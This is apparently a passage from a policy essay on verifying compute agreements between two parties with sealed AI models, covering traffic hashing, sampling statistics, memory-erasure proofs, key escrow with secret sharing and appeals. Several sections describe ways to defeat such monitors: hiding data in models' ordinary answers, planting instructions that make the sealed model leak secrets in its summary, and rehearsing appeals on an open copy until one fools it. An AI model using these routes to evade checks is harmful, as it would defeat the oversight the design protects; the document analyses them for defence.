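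B keeps the readable traffic and an index of which hashes cover which files. A accumulates hashes, from which it can't read the traffic. Weeks or years later, A picks some of the hashes at random. B then has to put the matching data into an isolated environment inside its own building, where computers from both sides check the data against the hashes, repeat the calculation that supposedly produced the data, and judge whether the work was allowed.

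The date of the hashes is most important in a later dispute, because A's device made them before anyone knew there would be a dispute or which day's traffic would matter. Once A has the hashes for March, B can't alter the March records unnoticed. A can also re-examine old records with better software, so B has to worry about detection methods that don't exist yet. An innocent B benefits too, because if a later, better model clears it, the clearance rests on records that B demonstrably hasn't changed since they were hashed.

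Cankaya and colleagues estimate that the disks needed to keep everything for a year would cost less than 1% as much as the data center itself. For a data center with 100,000 graphics chips, B would have to store at most 1,260 petabytes of readable traffic a year, on disks they price at about €22.5 million. The storage figure assumes a very wasteful format, with about 200 bytes of overhead per token, and they expect sensible compression to reduce it many times over.

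Cankaya's draft also contains a way of giving reasons that leaks much less than a paragraph would. When the computers find a breach, the result could identify the offending data by hash. The hashes would be meaningless to A, but B could look them up in its index and find the files it has to account for. B would still get no argument, but it would learn more than it would from a one-word verdict. If the sealed model has read both sides' records, this helps B only when the decisive file is B's own, because only A can look up the hashes of A's files.

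The design works best for models that answer customers, where the questions and answers cross the boundary as text. Monitoring a training run requires either a boundary around the whole cluster or taps on the much faster links inside it, and it is not yet known whether such taps are practical. The engineers' chat messages, which might show whether B regarded two jobs as one run, may never cross the data center's boundary, so for those A and B would still depend on commitments that each side makes for itself.

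Nobody has built the complete system. Taps, splitters and hashing chips are in commercial use, and stock exchanges use similar equipment to record trading, but Cankaya and colleagues describe their proposal as conceptual and in need of testing. It assumes that guards and sensors block every other channel for getting data out of the building. Even then, B could hide data in its models' ordinary answers. If replays tolerate small differences, Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a cluster of 200,000 chips could leak about 40 megabits per second this way, enough to copy out a one-terabyte model in under three days. They expect more exact replays to lower that rate.

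### What 3,000 clean checks are worth

A can't check everything, so it matters how much a random sample proves. If a fraction p of B's records is false, a single random check misses the problem with probability 1 − p. If A makes n independent checks, and each one would expose a false record if it hit one, the probability of finding at least one is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

According to Cankaya, if 0.1% of the records are false, 3,000 checks have a 95% chance of catching at least one. So if A makes 3,000 checks and finds no false records, it can say with 95% confidence that no more than 0.1% of B's records are false. The total number of records doesn't affect this result, so 3,000 checks give the same assurance for a small data center as for the largest in the world.

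B can use the same arithmetic to defend itself. If A claims that B doctored its logs throughout, B can invite A to draw 3,000 hashes, and a clean result makes the claim hard to sustain.

But if the records are spread evenly over the work, 0.1% of the work of a cluster with 100,000 chips is still as much as 100 chips do all year. A dispute may also depend on a single document. If B has a million messages on file and altered one of them, 3,000 random checks have a 0.3% chance of finding it. Sampling is poor at finding one decisive lie, though it is good at catching a party that cheats often, so A would do better to ask for the messages from the week in which the second job started.

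The formula also assumes that a check always recognizes a false record. This is nearly true when the check compares hashes, but not when a model reads the record and judges whether the work was allowed. If the model recognizes only half of the violations, the chance that 3,000 checks catch at least one at a 0.1% violation rate drops from 95% to 78%.

False alarms are a bigger problem. The invented model in the previous section wrongly flagged 1% of compliant parties. If it wrongly flagged the same share of compliant records, 3,000 checks on an honest B would produce about 30 false alarms, and B would almost never get the clean result that the formula requires. For an honest B to have a 95% chance of passing all 3,000 checks, the model could wrongly flag at most about one in 58,000 compliant records.

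Cankaya writes that an agreement would soon collapse if the inspecting side treated every technical fault as a deliberate violation. He wants the parties to test the system for typical false alarms before they rely on it. He also wants them to agree on steps of increasing disclosure that end in a finding of either error or malice, but he leaves those steps for others to work out. In practice, "3,000 clean checks" will probably mean 3,000 checks and some alarms that B has explained, which it can do only if it kept the files.

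### Showing that the inputs are gone

The parties also need evidence that the sealed environment kept nothing. A signed statement that the operator pressed "delete" is not enough. *Beyond Algorithmic Proofs* (2025) describes why ordinary methods fail. Deleting a file usually removes only the reference to it, and basic forensic tools can recover the contents. Overwriting is unreliable on solid-state drives because the drive's own software controls where new data are written, and the paper cites earlier work that found between 4% and 75% of the data might remain. Encrypting the data and destroying the key is more promising, but a copy of the key may survive somewhere.

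A better method relies on knowing the size of the machine's memory. The inspector has the machine fill all of it with random-looking data, then asks for the contents of randomly chosen locations. If every answer is correct, the machine must have stored nearly all of that data, which leaves almost no room for anything else. Computer scientists call this a proof of secure erasure.

The machine could cheat by storing less and computing the missing values on request, so the inspector sets a time limit. *Memory Wipes*, a post by samdorey for the engineering company Amodo Design, illustrates this with measurements. The machine generates the filling itself from a short seed, and each value depends on many earlier ones. The inspector allows one millisecond per answer. The test processor can compute about 40,900 hashes in that time, but recovering a missing value takes at least 65,536, so the machine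 can answer in time only if the value is already in memory.

A second way to cheat is to ask another computer for help. Earlier protocols assumed that the machine was cut off from the outside during the test. Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues (2024), in *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements*, proved three protocols secure under the weaker assumption that communication with any outside helper is relatively slow. *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols* (2025) found that, of the protocols it compared, only these three combine a formal proof, a limit on the cheater's chances and no need for isolation. It also found that under realistic conditions they can't guarantee that the machine has erased close to all of its memory. Another protocol, DFKP, has a formal proof and guarantees full erasure, but lacks at least one of the other two properties. A sealed model's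 machine should be disconnected anyway, so A and B could probably accept the need for isolation and get the fuller erasure.

Wiping a machine takes a tolerable amount of time if it has no disks. From tests on smaller and older hardware, samdorey estimates that wiping the working memory of one tray of Nvidia's GB200 system would take about 43 minutes. Including the tray's 15 terabytes of disk raises the estimate to more than 24 hours, because disks can't sustain their advertised speed. A test drive rated at 4,000 megabytes per second averaged about 160 over a full write. The filler data also has to occupy the whole machine at once, since otherwise the operator could move the secret data from one part to another ahead of the test. For A and B, the simplest answer is a sealed environment without disks, where the records are only ever held in memory.

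The test can never cover all of the memory, because the wiping program and the drivers take up some of it. *Memory Wipes* estimates this remainder at less than one gibibyte if engineers strip the system down. That is negligible if the concern is a stolen model, which may take up a thousand times as much space. But A and B are worried about logs and chat messages, and a gibibyte can hold more than 150 million words of plain text. They would also want to switch the machine off or inspect the remainder by hand.

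A successful wipe shows that the machine is empty at the end, but not that nobody copied the records while the model was still reading them. If B later suspects a leak, it will need logs of what crossed the machine's cables during the run and of who was in the room, so the wipe should not erase either.

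## Can a log be kept in escrow without giving up the secrecy?

Wiping the machine destroys the records and the model's reasoning, and B must then rely on A to produce A's originals. An escrowed log could preserve both the records and the reasoning. Before the wipe, the sealed environment encrypts a log of the run and releases the encrypted version (the ciphertext). The keyholders may use the key only under conditions that A and B agreed on beforehand, and they destroy it when the time for appeals runs out.

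A commitment can't replace such a log, because it identifies a file without containing it. *A Survey On Secure Machine Learning* (2025) describes Cerebro, a system for training a model jointly on several parties' private data. Each party commits to its data, and Cerebro can later check that the data haven't changed. But if a party claims to have lost its data, Cerebro can't recover them.

### Writing the log

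A and B first have to choose between a full log and a thin one. A full log contains the input files, so an appeal can go ahead even if A has deleted its copies. A thin log contains the prompt, the model's settings, its reasoning and answer, and a hash of every file the model opened. It may be only a few megabytes, but a tribunal judging the question afresh would still need A's originals.

*Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) describes much of what such a record needs, for government agencies. In its scheme, an agency that decides cases by computer publishes cryptographic commitments to its program, the inputs and the outcome, along with a zero-knowledge proof that the program produces that outcome from those inputs. If somebody later challenges the decision, a court can order the agency to open the commitments.

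They also explain how to record a model's random choices. A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so the same files could produce "breach" on one run and "no breach" on the next. The remedy is to derive all the random choices from one short number, the seed, and to log it. Nobody should be able to pick the seed alone, since an operator who favored A could try seeds until the model answered "breach by B". Instead, A and B can each commit to a number, then reveal both and add them to get the seed. The seed is unpredictable as long as at least one of them chose at random.

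Kim (2017), in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination*, replied that technical tools alone can't prevent discriminatory outcomes, because the causes of bias often lie outside the code. Similarly, even a perfect log wouldn't help B if B objects to the agreed definition of a training run.

The encryption has to happen inside the sealed environment, the only place where both sides' records exist together. The attested program generates a random key, encrypts the log with it and adds the ciphertext to the run's signed certificate, so B can check years later that the archived ciphertext came from its own run.

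Escrow weakens the original design in one respect, because a large file now leaves the environment along with the short verdict. A rigged program could encrypt B's records with a key that A already knows, and the result would look exactly like ciphertext made with the proper key. Both sides therefore have to inspect the encryption code as closely as everything else. A could also estimate how much B submitted from the file's length, because A knows how much it submitted. Padding every log to the same length prevents this. Frankle, Park and colleagues (2018), in *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes*, suggest the same padding for secret surveillance requests, whose length could otherwise leak.

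A, B and a neutral archive can each store a copy of the ciphertext, so that none of them can destroy it alone. The copies are unreadable without the key as long as the encryption holds.

### Splitting the key

Whoever holds the whole key can read everything. *Acsesor*, a design for storing and recovering secrets, calls services that keep other people's keys "ripe targets for exploitation", exposed to both leaks and insiders. The usual solution is to split the key so that no single holder can use it. Adi Shamir published the standard method in 1979, and an example with small numbers can be checked by hand.

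Let the key be 7. The program picks a random slope, say 3, and forms the line

f(x) = 7 + 3x modulo 11

where "modulo 11" means keeping only the remainder after division by 11. The values at x = 1, 2 and 3 are 10, 13 and 16, which become 10, 2 and 5. A gets 10, B gets 2 and the neutral gets 5. The program then erases the key and the slope.

Any two holders can recover the 7 by extending their line back to x = 0:

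- B and the neutral see a rise of 3 in one step. Two steps back from B's share gives 2 − 6 = −4, which is 7 modulo 11.
- A and B see a change of −8 in one step, which is 3 modulo 11. One step back from A's share gives 10 − 3 = 7.
- A and the neutral see a change of −5 over two steps. That is 6 modulo 11, or 3 per step, and again 10 − 3 = 7.

A learns nothing about the key from its share of 10 alone. If the key were 0, the slope would be 10, and if the key were 1, the slope would be 9. Each of the eleven possible keys matches exactly one slope, and the program was equally likely to pick any slope. Real systems do the same arithmetic with keys of 128 or 256 bits and a much larger prime number in place of 11.

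The split also tolerates one lost share, though a dishonest holder can exploit the loss. Suppose the neutral's share is lost and A hands over 9 instead of its real share, 10. Combined with B's 2, this gives a key of 5, which won't decrypt the log. B can't prove that A lied, since A will say that B did. To prevent this, the program can publish a commitment to each share when it creates the shares.

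### Who can block an opening, and who can cheat

| Who can open the log | Who can block B's appeal | Who could read the log in secret |
|---|---|---|
| A and B together | A | Nobody, unless both agree |
| Any two of A, B and a neutral | A and the neutral together | The neutral with either party |
| Only a fresh copy of the attested program | Whoever controls the machine | Anyone who can break the chip |

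The first arrangement protects secrets best, but it is the worst for appeals because A, having won, will refuse to let the log be opened. The agreement could cancel the verdict whenever the winner refuses, but then a guilty B would appeal every time, hoping that A values its secrets more than the verdict.

If any two of the three shareholders can open the log, A can't stop B and the neutral from opening it, so the neutral in effect decides every contested case. The danger is that a neutral who works for A could combine shares with A on a laptop without B ever knowing. More neutrals make this harder. If A, B and three neutrals hold shares and opening the log takes three, A has to corrupt two neutrals. But the three neutrals could then open the log without either party, which some governments would probably never accept.

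The third arrangement removes human keyholders. The auditor-in-a-box paper (2026) proposes a storage design of this kind for a different pair of parties with conflicting interests, an AI developer and its customer. Some customers want the developer to keep none of their conversations, but the developer can then check only one message at a time and will miss somebody who assembles a dangerous request across several messages.

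In the proposed compromise, the two sides first sign a plan that fixes what the developer may look for. The sealed environment creates a pair of keys and publishes the public one, which can encrypt but not decrypt. The developer uses this key to encrypt each conversation and stores only the ciphertext. The private key never leaves the environment in readable form, and only the same program, restarted on the same chip, can recover it. To run a check, the developer submits the signed plan, the ciphertext and a question. The program rejects questions outside the plan, decrypts the logs internally and releases only the agreed output, which could be a single bit.

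The design's developers acknowledge that it is no longer zero retention. The logs exist and could leak if security is poor. The public demonstration is much less mature than the design. It may lose users' data when the machine restarts, anyone can sign in as both parties, and no determined opponent has tested it.

The advantage for A and B is that no person would ever read the log, even on appeal. But tying the key to one chip creates new ways to lose it. The chip may fail, or its owner may destroy it after winning. A security patch also changes the program's fingerprint, so the patched version can't recover the key. If B appeals because somebody has found a flaw in the program, the appeal would have to run on the flawed version, unless both sides had approved a way to pass the key to a successor.

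A and B could encrypt the log twice, once with the chip's key and once with a key split among three holders. To read it, a spy would then have to break the chip and corrupt two of the holders. But losing either key would make the log unreadable.

*When Safety Checks Become Privacy Risks* (2026) proposes auditing AI agents with homomorphic encryption, which lets a server calculate with data it can't read. The server never decrypts the data, so its logs and backups contain only ciphertext. This assumes that the server doesn't collude with the keyholder, so A and B would still have to decide who holds the key.

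### When may somebody open it?

Escrow has precedents in wiretapping, where the target can't know about the search and the public wants to prevent abuse. Frankle and colleagues describe a 2012 design that encrypts copies of all wiretapped data so that only courts and other auditors can read them. Another design keeps a log of surveillance actions, much of it encrypted with a "secret escrow key".

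US judges often seal surveillance orders for a limited time and then forget to unseal them, and outsiders can't ask for a document whose existence they don't suspect. In their own proposed system, the judge posts a commitment to each order and the date when its seal expires on a public ledger that nobody can edit, so anyone can see which seals are overdue. A ledger for A and B could similarly show the deadline for appeals, the date for destroying the key and every authorized opening.

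Some readers of the ledger might learn too much from an entry recording that somebody had opened the log of B's March inspection. Frankle and colleagues built a zero-knowledge proof that shows a hidden record matches one of a long list without revealing which one. The proof is 287 bytes long, and a computer took about a third of a second to check it with a list of 1,000 entries. The keyholders could use such a proof to show that they opened a log they were allowed to open.

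No ledger can show that people recorded everything they did. Frankle and colleagues concede that a police agency and a company acting together could post nothing, or post a consistent set of lies. A and B are better off because the attested program writes the log itself, though it would still copy a forged file into the log.

*Deflating Mass-Surveillance Attempts in the Post-Snowden Era* (Bruschi, Esposito and colleagues) proposes building the opening conditions into the encryption. The data could be decrypted only when a computer-checkable condition was met, and decrypting it would leave a public trace. A computer could check that B appealed within 90 days and that two of three arbitrators signed the order, but the arbitrators would have to decide for themselves, before signing, whether B has a plausible case.

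The rules must also specify who may read what. A simple precaution is to encrypt the log in compartments, with separate keys for A's files, B's files and the model's reasoning about both. If a fire destroyed B's originals, for example, B could then recover its files from the log without exposing A's. For the mixed compartment, the safest reader is another sealed program that answers only questions the parties listed in advance. *Holding Secrets Accountable* (Lycklama, Viand and colleagues, 2024) uses such a list in Arc, a system for auditing machine learning on private data. Arc rejects any audit that isn't on the list and flags whoever requested it as malicious.

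Making each log slow to open can limit the damage if the keyholders turn out to be corrupt. In the 1990s, cryptographers who worried about mass wiretapping designed a form of escrow in which the authority needs a long computation to recover each user's key. It could do this for a few suspects but not for a whole population. If each of A and B's logs took a computer a week to open, that would be a short delay for an appeal, but a thief with two hundred logs would need nearly four years to open them all on the same machine.

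### Destroying the key

When the deadline passes, destroying the key makes every copy of the ciphertext unreadable, so nobody has to find and delete them all. A 256-bit key is only 32 bytes long, even if the ciphertext is a terabyte. NIST's *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (2025), the US government's guide to wiping storage, calls this method "cryptographic erase". A July draft of the guide defines sanitization as making access to the data "infeasible for a given level of effort". By that standard, erasing the key can count as erasing the log if the key can't be recovered and the encryption is strong.

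Escrow makes the first condition harder to meet. BitRaser, which sells erasure software, summarizes the guide as warning that the method may not be suitable when keys are backed up, escrowed or stored externally. NIST (2025) says the new edition clarifies when keys managed outside the device may be acceptable, so escrow doesn't automatically rule out the method.

Splitting the key among three holders helps because if any two destroy their shares, the third share reveals nothing and no one can decrypt the log. B therefore doesn't need A to be honest about deletion if B and the neutral both delete their shares. But neither can prove that it did, because a share is short enough to copy onto a slip of paper. It would be better to put each share in a tamper-resistant chip that never displays it, and to have both sides watch someone crush the chips.

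The deletion date is hard to choose. *IMMACULATE* (2026) describes a way to check that a company runs the AI model it sells. The company keeps data from each run and may delete them after a set time if the customer hasn't asked for an audit. A and B could set 90 days, extended only while an appeal is pending. But if a hardware flaw came to light ten months after the verdict, as in the earlier example, B would have no log left. A court might also order one of them to preserve its share beyond the agreed date, so the agreement needs a rule for that.

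### The party that agreed only because everything would vanish

A may have accepted the sealed check because its records would disappear afterwards. In that case, A will stay out if the agreement adds escrow, and B will have no verdict to appeal. I think this is the most serious problem with escrow. Better cryptography doesn't remove it, because A may distrust any copy outside its control.

Arms control negotiations have met the same reluctance, stalling because states fear handing over militarily significant information too early. *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (Philippe, Glaser and Felten, 2019) proposes a way around this and applies it to North Korea. A state declares all its sites and weapons at the outset, but the other side at first receives only a cryptographic commitment to the declaration. The state then reveals the declaration piece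 by piece, in step with inspections and diplomacy. Although the scheme is called an escrow, the state can still refuse to reveal the next piece, which is probably why a wary state might accept it.

Arc similarly stores no shared log and gives each client a short receipt. For an audit, the parties supply their original data again, and the receipt shows whether anyone has changed it. If somebody blocks the audit, Arc identifies them. This can deter A from withholding its logs, but if A does so anyway, B still doesn't get the logs it needs.

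Several replies to A are possible. If the agreement obliges A to keep its originals for appeals, the records will survive anyway. A thin log would put much less of A's material in escrow, although the model's reasoning may quote the most sensitive lines. A also doesn't know in advance which side will lose, so A may need the log too.

The most promising reply is to let A choose and make the consequences of a verdict depend on that choice. A verdict backed by an escrowed log could trigger penalties, while one without a log could trigger only talks or a further inspection. Two companies might well accept escrow on those terms, but states whose records touch on military programs would more likely settle for a thin log or none.

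### What the risk costs

Suppose the chance of somebody compromising the escrow is 2% a year, a rate invented for illustration. The risk of a leak is then about 0.5% over 90 days, 9.6% over five years (1 − 0.98⁵) and 18% over ten years.

Whether that is too much depends on what the log is worth. In the earlier example with 2% real breaches, 9.8 of every 1,000 checks ended in a false finding. Suppose a false finding costs the innocent party $1 billion and an escrowed log would overturn half of them. The log is then worth about $4.9 million per check. If a leak would cost $500 million, the expected loss is $2.5 million when the log is kept for 90 days and $48 million when it is kept for five years. With these invented figures, the expected loss exceeds the log's value after about six months.

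The sum leaves out the fact that secrets about training methods lose value as the methods age, which favors longer storage, and the risk that a single break-in at an archive could expose a hundred logs at once. The sum also depends on the assumption that the risk ends when the holders destroy the key.

That last assumption fails if someone copies the ciphertext now and waits for the encryption to become breakable. The theft may leave no trace, and destroying the key years later wouldn't protect the stolen copy. Older public-key methods are the most likely to fail, because a large quantum computer could break them. The auditor-in-a-box design encrypts its logs with a public key, so it would need one of the newer methods meant to resist quantum computers.

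Frankle and colleagues recommend a stronger guarantee, which they call perfect confidentiality, where a leak would be catastrophic, as in national security, or where secrecy has to outlast foreseeable advances in computing. This guarantee holds even against an attacker with unlimited computing power. A and B could get it by splitting the log itself instead of a key. The program would treat the log as a long string of numbers and split each one as it split the 7, so a thief with one share would learn nothing about the contents, however long he waited. Each share would be as large as the log, which is easy to store for a thin log and practical even for a terabyte.

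He could still steal A's share this year and the neutral's in three years. To prevent this, the holders can refresh their shares by adding a second line that passes through zero, such as 4x. The shares 10, 2 and 5 become 3, 10 and 6, which lie on the line 7 + 7x modulo 11 and still give 7. But A's old 10 and the neutral's new 6 give 1 instead of 7. Lycklama and colleagues cite this upkeep as one reason not to store large amounts of shared secret data for long periods. Refreshing also protects the log only if the holders delete their old shares each time.

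## Can an appeal be heard without showing anyone the evidence?

An escrowed log preserves the evidence, but an arbitrator who opens it to decide B's appeal also learns A's secrets. A and B can avoid this by sending the appeal back to the sealed model. Nobody then reads the records, and B learns only whether the finding stands.

### How the prototype hears an appeal

*Auditor in a box* describes a procedure of this kind. Both sides first sign a plan, an ordered list of steps that fixes what goes into the sealed environment (the box), what the box does with it and what comes out. Some steps are short programs, and both sides sign their exact text. Other steps call a language model, and for each one the plan names a single open model and the written rules it has to follow.

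If the model flags something, the flagged party has a set time to respond. It can offer the smallest change to the data that removes the flag. For example, if a typing error misled the model, the party corrects the error and the box runs the check again. The party can also propose a second question whose answer would show that the flag was a mistake. In the post's example, the model flags a name as a reference to a public figure, and the answer to the second question shows that the name belongs to an internal product.

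The box judges both kinds of response under prompts that both sides have signed, so the flagged party can't use an appeal to smuggle data out, and the other side can't use one to widen the inquiry. *Enabling Verifiably-Scoped Monitoring through Large Language Models and Trusted Compute* proposes a two-party protocol built on such a plan, in which both parties must sign again for any change of scope. Having already won, A could veto any second question that the original plan didn't cover. B needs the plan to include a list of permitted follow-up questions from the start, or a neutral party who can approve new ones.

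A public ledger that nobody can edit records every appeal and every rejection. When an appeal succeeds, a model inside the box adds a summary of a few words, such as "Corrected a misspelled name," but the ledger never shows the data. It is meant to deter a dishonest party from submitting one small variation after another until something gets past the model. Such attempts would leave a long trail of rejections, while an honest party's ledger should show an occasional correction that was accepted the first time.

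*Auditor in a box* calls the software a basic prototype. The prototype runs example plans from start to finish on real confidential hardware, but it has the security gaps described earlier, and two people would find it hard to use for a problem of their own. The post reports no figures on how often appeals succeed, so the rates below are invented.

The procedure also assumes that the box can run the check again, which it can't do once the operator has erased the inputs. The parties could delay the erasure until the appeal period ends, rather than depend on A to resubmit its originals. At the 2% yearly risk of a leak assumed earlier for escrow, holding the records for another 14 days adds a risk of about 0.08%. If a leak would cost $500 million, the expected loss is about $390,000 per check. The records would have to stay in the machine's memory throughout, so a power cut could end the appeal.

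### Does an innocent party always have the evidence?

The procedure depends on the claim that a flagged party has exonerating evidence "exactly when the flag was spurious". This is nearly true in the post's intended case, where an AI company wants to ask a question about its customers' encrypted conversations and the box wrongly rejects the question as out of scope. The company wrote the question, so it can see which words might have caused the rejection and explain them.

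B is in a different position. Suppose its log mistakenly lists 20,480 chips instead of 2,048. B deletes the extra zero, the box reruns the check, and the flag disappears. But if B really had used 20,480 chips, it could have deleted the same zero. A small edit can remove almost any finding that depends on a number, so removing the flag this way proves very little. The box should accept the correction only if other records support it. If purchase orders that B committed to before the verdict show that it never owned more than 4,096 chips, the typing error becomes believable.

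B also has to know which line to correct, and it can't learn that from a one-word verdict. If B can think of ten equally likely causes and has three attempts, it has a 30% chance of addressing the right one. Rowstron saw how much the reasons help when he had his own system compare its code with a draft of his paper. The system found that the code only partly matched, and its full verdict named two missing safeguards, including the cap on the number of questions. A later audit found the cap in place. With only the word "partially", he would have had to guess what was missing. For B, the cause may even be in A's files, in which case guessing won't help.

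Accusations of a secret training run are harder still, because B has to show that no such run took place. *Auditor in a box* distinguishes between proving that a declared activity takes place and proving that nothing else does, and its pipelines provide only the first by default. For the second, it relies on a human auditor who has access to the whole system and returns repeatedly. The claim that an interactive appeal can resolve "basically any dispute" therefore does not cover disputes about secret runs.

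B may still be able to prove that it didn't do a run above a certain size. Say B has 10,000 chips, and its logs account for all but 240,000 of the 7.44 million chip-hours in a 31-day month. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, B could have done at most about 3.5 × 10²³ operations in the missing hours, too few for a run that breaks a limit of 10²⁴. But this clears B only if A accepts that B has no other chips.

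Sometimes the evidence existed but B no longer has it. B may have deleted the originals, which a commitment can't restore, or the engineer who could explain them may have left. If the two sides interpret the word "run" differently, even complete files may not contain a fact that settles the dispute.

### One appeal helps, and twenty do harm

In the running example, 1,000 checks produce 19 correct findings of breach and 9.8 false ones, so 34% of the findings are wrong. Suppose that every flagged party appeals once, and that the appeal clears 80% of the innocent and 5% of the guilty. That leaves 1.96 false findings and 18.05 correct ones:

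1.96 / (1.96 + 18.05) = 9.8%

The appeal cut the share of wrong findings from 34% to about 10%. It cleared 7.84 innocent parties and 0.95 guilty ones, so about one in nine of those cleared was guilty.

These figures don't support the post's suggestion that designers with a good appeals process can use a more sensitive model. For the sensitive model in the earlier example, the same appeal would cut the share of wrong findings from 71% to 34%, the same as the ordinary model's share without an appeal. After appeals, the sensitive model would still catch 0.76 more breaches per 1,000 checks than the ordinary one, but would leave 7.84 more innocent parties condemned. To cut wrong findings to 10%, the appeal would have to clear about 96% of the innocent parties.

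Repeated appeals are more dangerous. If each attempt has a 5% chance of wrongly clearing a guilty party, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is:

P = 1 − 0.95ⁿ

For 20 attempts, that is 64%. An innocent party also gains from extra attempts, but how much depends on why its first appeal failed. If the party was just unlucky, it has the same 80% chance the next time. If the misleading line is in A's files, the appeal will probably fail every time. The table shows both cases.

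| Attempts allowed | Chance that a guilty party gets off | Wrong findings if innocent parties fail by bad luck | Wrong findings if the same innocent parties always fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 9.8% | 9.8% |
| 2 | 10% | 2.2% | 10.3% |
| 3 | 14% | 0.5% | 10.7% |
| 10 | 40% | almost none | 14.7% |
| 20 | 64% | almost none | 22.3% |

The last column rises because extra attempts clear only guilty parties, so the innocent make up a growing share of those still condemned. Even if failures are pure bad luck, a third attempt clears about 0.3 more innocent parties and about 0.9 more guilty ones per 1,000 checks. In that case, the second attempt still clears more innocent parties than guilty ones.

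The parties can calculate a limit from the risk they will accept. If c is the chance that one attempt clears a guilty party, and t is the highest total chance they will tolerate, then:

n ≤ ln(1 − t) / ln(1 − c)

If an undeserved appeal has a 5% chance of succeeding on each attempt, and the highest acceptable chance over all attempts is 10%, each person can have at most two attempts. Lowering the chance per attempt to 1% would allow ten. Testing has to establish that chance first, using testers who deliberately try to win undeserved appeals, because appeals made by honest mistake would give too low a figure.

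The limit also affects whether cheating is worthwhile. Cankaya relies on a result by the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell that a cheat who wants to stay hidden is deterred when the chance of detection times the cost of being caught exceeds the expected gain. If being caught costs $1 billion and the model catches 95% of breaches, the expected cost of cheating is $950 million without appeals. One appeal reduces this to about $900 million, and 20 appeals reduce it to about $340 million.

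### Can the ledger spot a cheat?

If attempts were independent, five rejections in a row would be strong evidence of guilt. An innocent party would have a 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%, chance of being rejected five times, and a guilty party would have a 77% chance, making the guilty around 2,400 times as likely to have such a record. But if a fifth of innocent parties can never win because the evidence is out of their reach, the guilty are only about four times as likely to have one. A tribunal that read the ledger as the post suggests would then be harshest on the innocent parties who couldn't reach the evidence they needed.

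A careful cheat may leave no evidence. The model is open, so B can try thousands of appeals on its own copy and file only the one that worked. B can't test them perfectly without A's files, but an appeal that concerns only B's log may not depend on those files. The 5% figure would then be far too low, and a limit of two attempts would offer little protection.

To defend against planted instructions, the post suggests approving several models in advance and letting the box pick one at random, which could also help here. A trick that fools only one of five models would then work 20% of the time. If the box picks again for each attempt, three attempts raise the chance of at least one success to 49%. If it keeps the same model, a cheater with a separate trick for each model has a 60% chance of using the right one within three attempts. Random choice therefore helps most when B has only one attempt.

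The appeals process can also weaken the system by making false alarms seem normal. Cankaya warns that deterrence suffers if a cheat knows it can pass off a detected anomaly as a malfunction. If honest companies regularly win appeals over typing errors, a dishonest one will use the same excuse. The accepted appeals in the ledger therefore deserve as much attention as the rejected ones. If B corrects the chip count four times in a year, always downwards, somebody should look at how B keeps its logs.

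### What an appeal gives away

Each yes-or-no answer can leak one bit. Rowstron gives the extreme case, in which an attacker asks whether the first bit of a secret key is 1, then asks about the second, and learns the whole key in as many questions as it has bits. Appeals can leak A's records in the same way if the verdict on B depends on them.

Suppose the agreement says that neither side may use more than 1.2 times as much compute as the other's largest run. B loses and submits a "corrected" figure for its own run. B learns from the box's ruling whether that figure is above or below 1.2 times A's. Each correction can halve the range in which A's figure could lie, so 20 corrections would narrow it to about a millionth of the range B started with.

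Ending the case at the first success prevents most of this leakage. Twenty attempts then have only 21 possible outcomes, because B succeeds at one of them or at none, so they reveal at most 4.4 bits instead of 20. With a limit of two attempts, there are three outcomes and at most 1.6 bits. The parties also have to add up the leakage over all their cases, since B could otherwise learn a few more bits with each new case.

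The ledger can leak more information than the answers do. Its public summary of about five tokens could carry some 85 bits, using Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues' ceiling of 17 bits per token. An instruction planted in the data might get the model to put confidential information in that summary. Limiting the summary to one of 16 standard phrases would reduce its capacity to four bits. Rowstron suggests a fixed response time of perhaps 20 minutes to stop leaks through timing, but did not build it.

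Follow-up questions leak information from B to A. If B asks for approval of the question "Did job 15 start from random weights?", A learns that job 15 existed and why B thinks it matters. If the signed plan includes a list of questions, B can choose one by number inside the box, and A sees only whether the appeal succeeded.

### Correction, new evidence or a fresh start

The post's two kinds of response work best when B can identify something the model misread. But B might instead have documents the model never saw, or want the whole case heard again.

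| Kind of appeal | What B has to know | What it needs from A | How a guilty B would cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correcting an error | Which line misled the model | Nothing, if the box still holds A's files | Edit away the breach |
| Hearing new evidence | What information the model lacked | The same | Forge documents or pick only the helpful ones |
| Starting again with fresh inputs | Nothing about the mistake | A's records again | Hope that the model misses the breach this time |

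New evidence is the right remedy when a capable model lacked information. *Auditor in a box* gives the example of the software that allocates a cluster's chips to jobs, which a model may misunderstand without context from outside the box. B could submit the software's manual, but B chooses what to submit and may have written some of it after losing.

The date of a document therefore matters more than its contents. If A's devices hashed B's traffic at the time, as in Cankaya's design, B can use its index of the hashes to submit one exonerating message to the sealed model without the rest of the month's traffic. Nobody has to trust the index, because the message must still match the hash that A's devices made.

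If B has no idea what went wrong, its only option is a fresh start. This doesn't take long, since Rowstron's audits of 21 codebases took about 20 to 85 minutes each. If the second hearing were independent of the first, it would again flag only 1% of innocent parties, so it would clear 99% of the false findings. It would also miss 5% of real breaches. But a badly worded rule or a planted line would mislead the model again. If such lasting causes produced a fifth of the false findings, the new hearing would clear about 79% of all false findings, close to the 80% assumed above. Using a different model might remove some of these causes, but the rule would still be badly worded.

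The harder problem is where to get the fresh inputs. If both sides resubmit the files they committed to, the new hearing covers the same evidence, with the same gaps. If B picks other records, it will pick the ones that favor it. It would be fairer for A or a neutral party to choose from traffic that A's devices hashed at the time, but B could choose from A's records in the same way only if A's own data center had the same kind of monitoring.

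If nobody kept the March records, the parties could inspect April's instead. A clean result for April would be a good reason to lift restrictions on B, but it would not show that the March verdict was wrong, because B could have stopped cheating as soon as it lost.

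## What does a re-run by the same model, or by a second one, show?

If the March records still exist, a tribunal can give them to a model again. Running the same model (a replay) tests whether the machine computed the verdict it released. Asking a different model (second-model review) gives a second opinion on whether B broke the limit. B may want both, since the complaint that the machine was rigged is separate from the complaint that the model misread the log.

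A re-run by either model needs the inputs, so it has to be done before the operator erases them, or else use a copy held in escrow or originals that match the parties' commitments.

| Source of the inputs | How long B has | Who can prevent the re-run |
|---|---|---|
| The sealed environment, before erasure | Hours or days | Whoever controls the machine |
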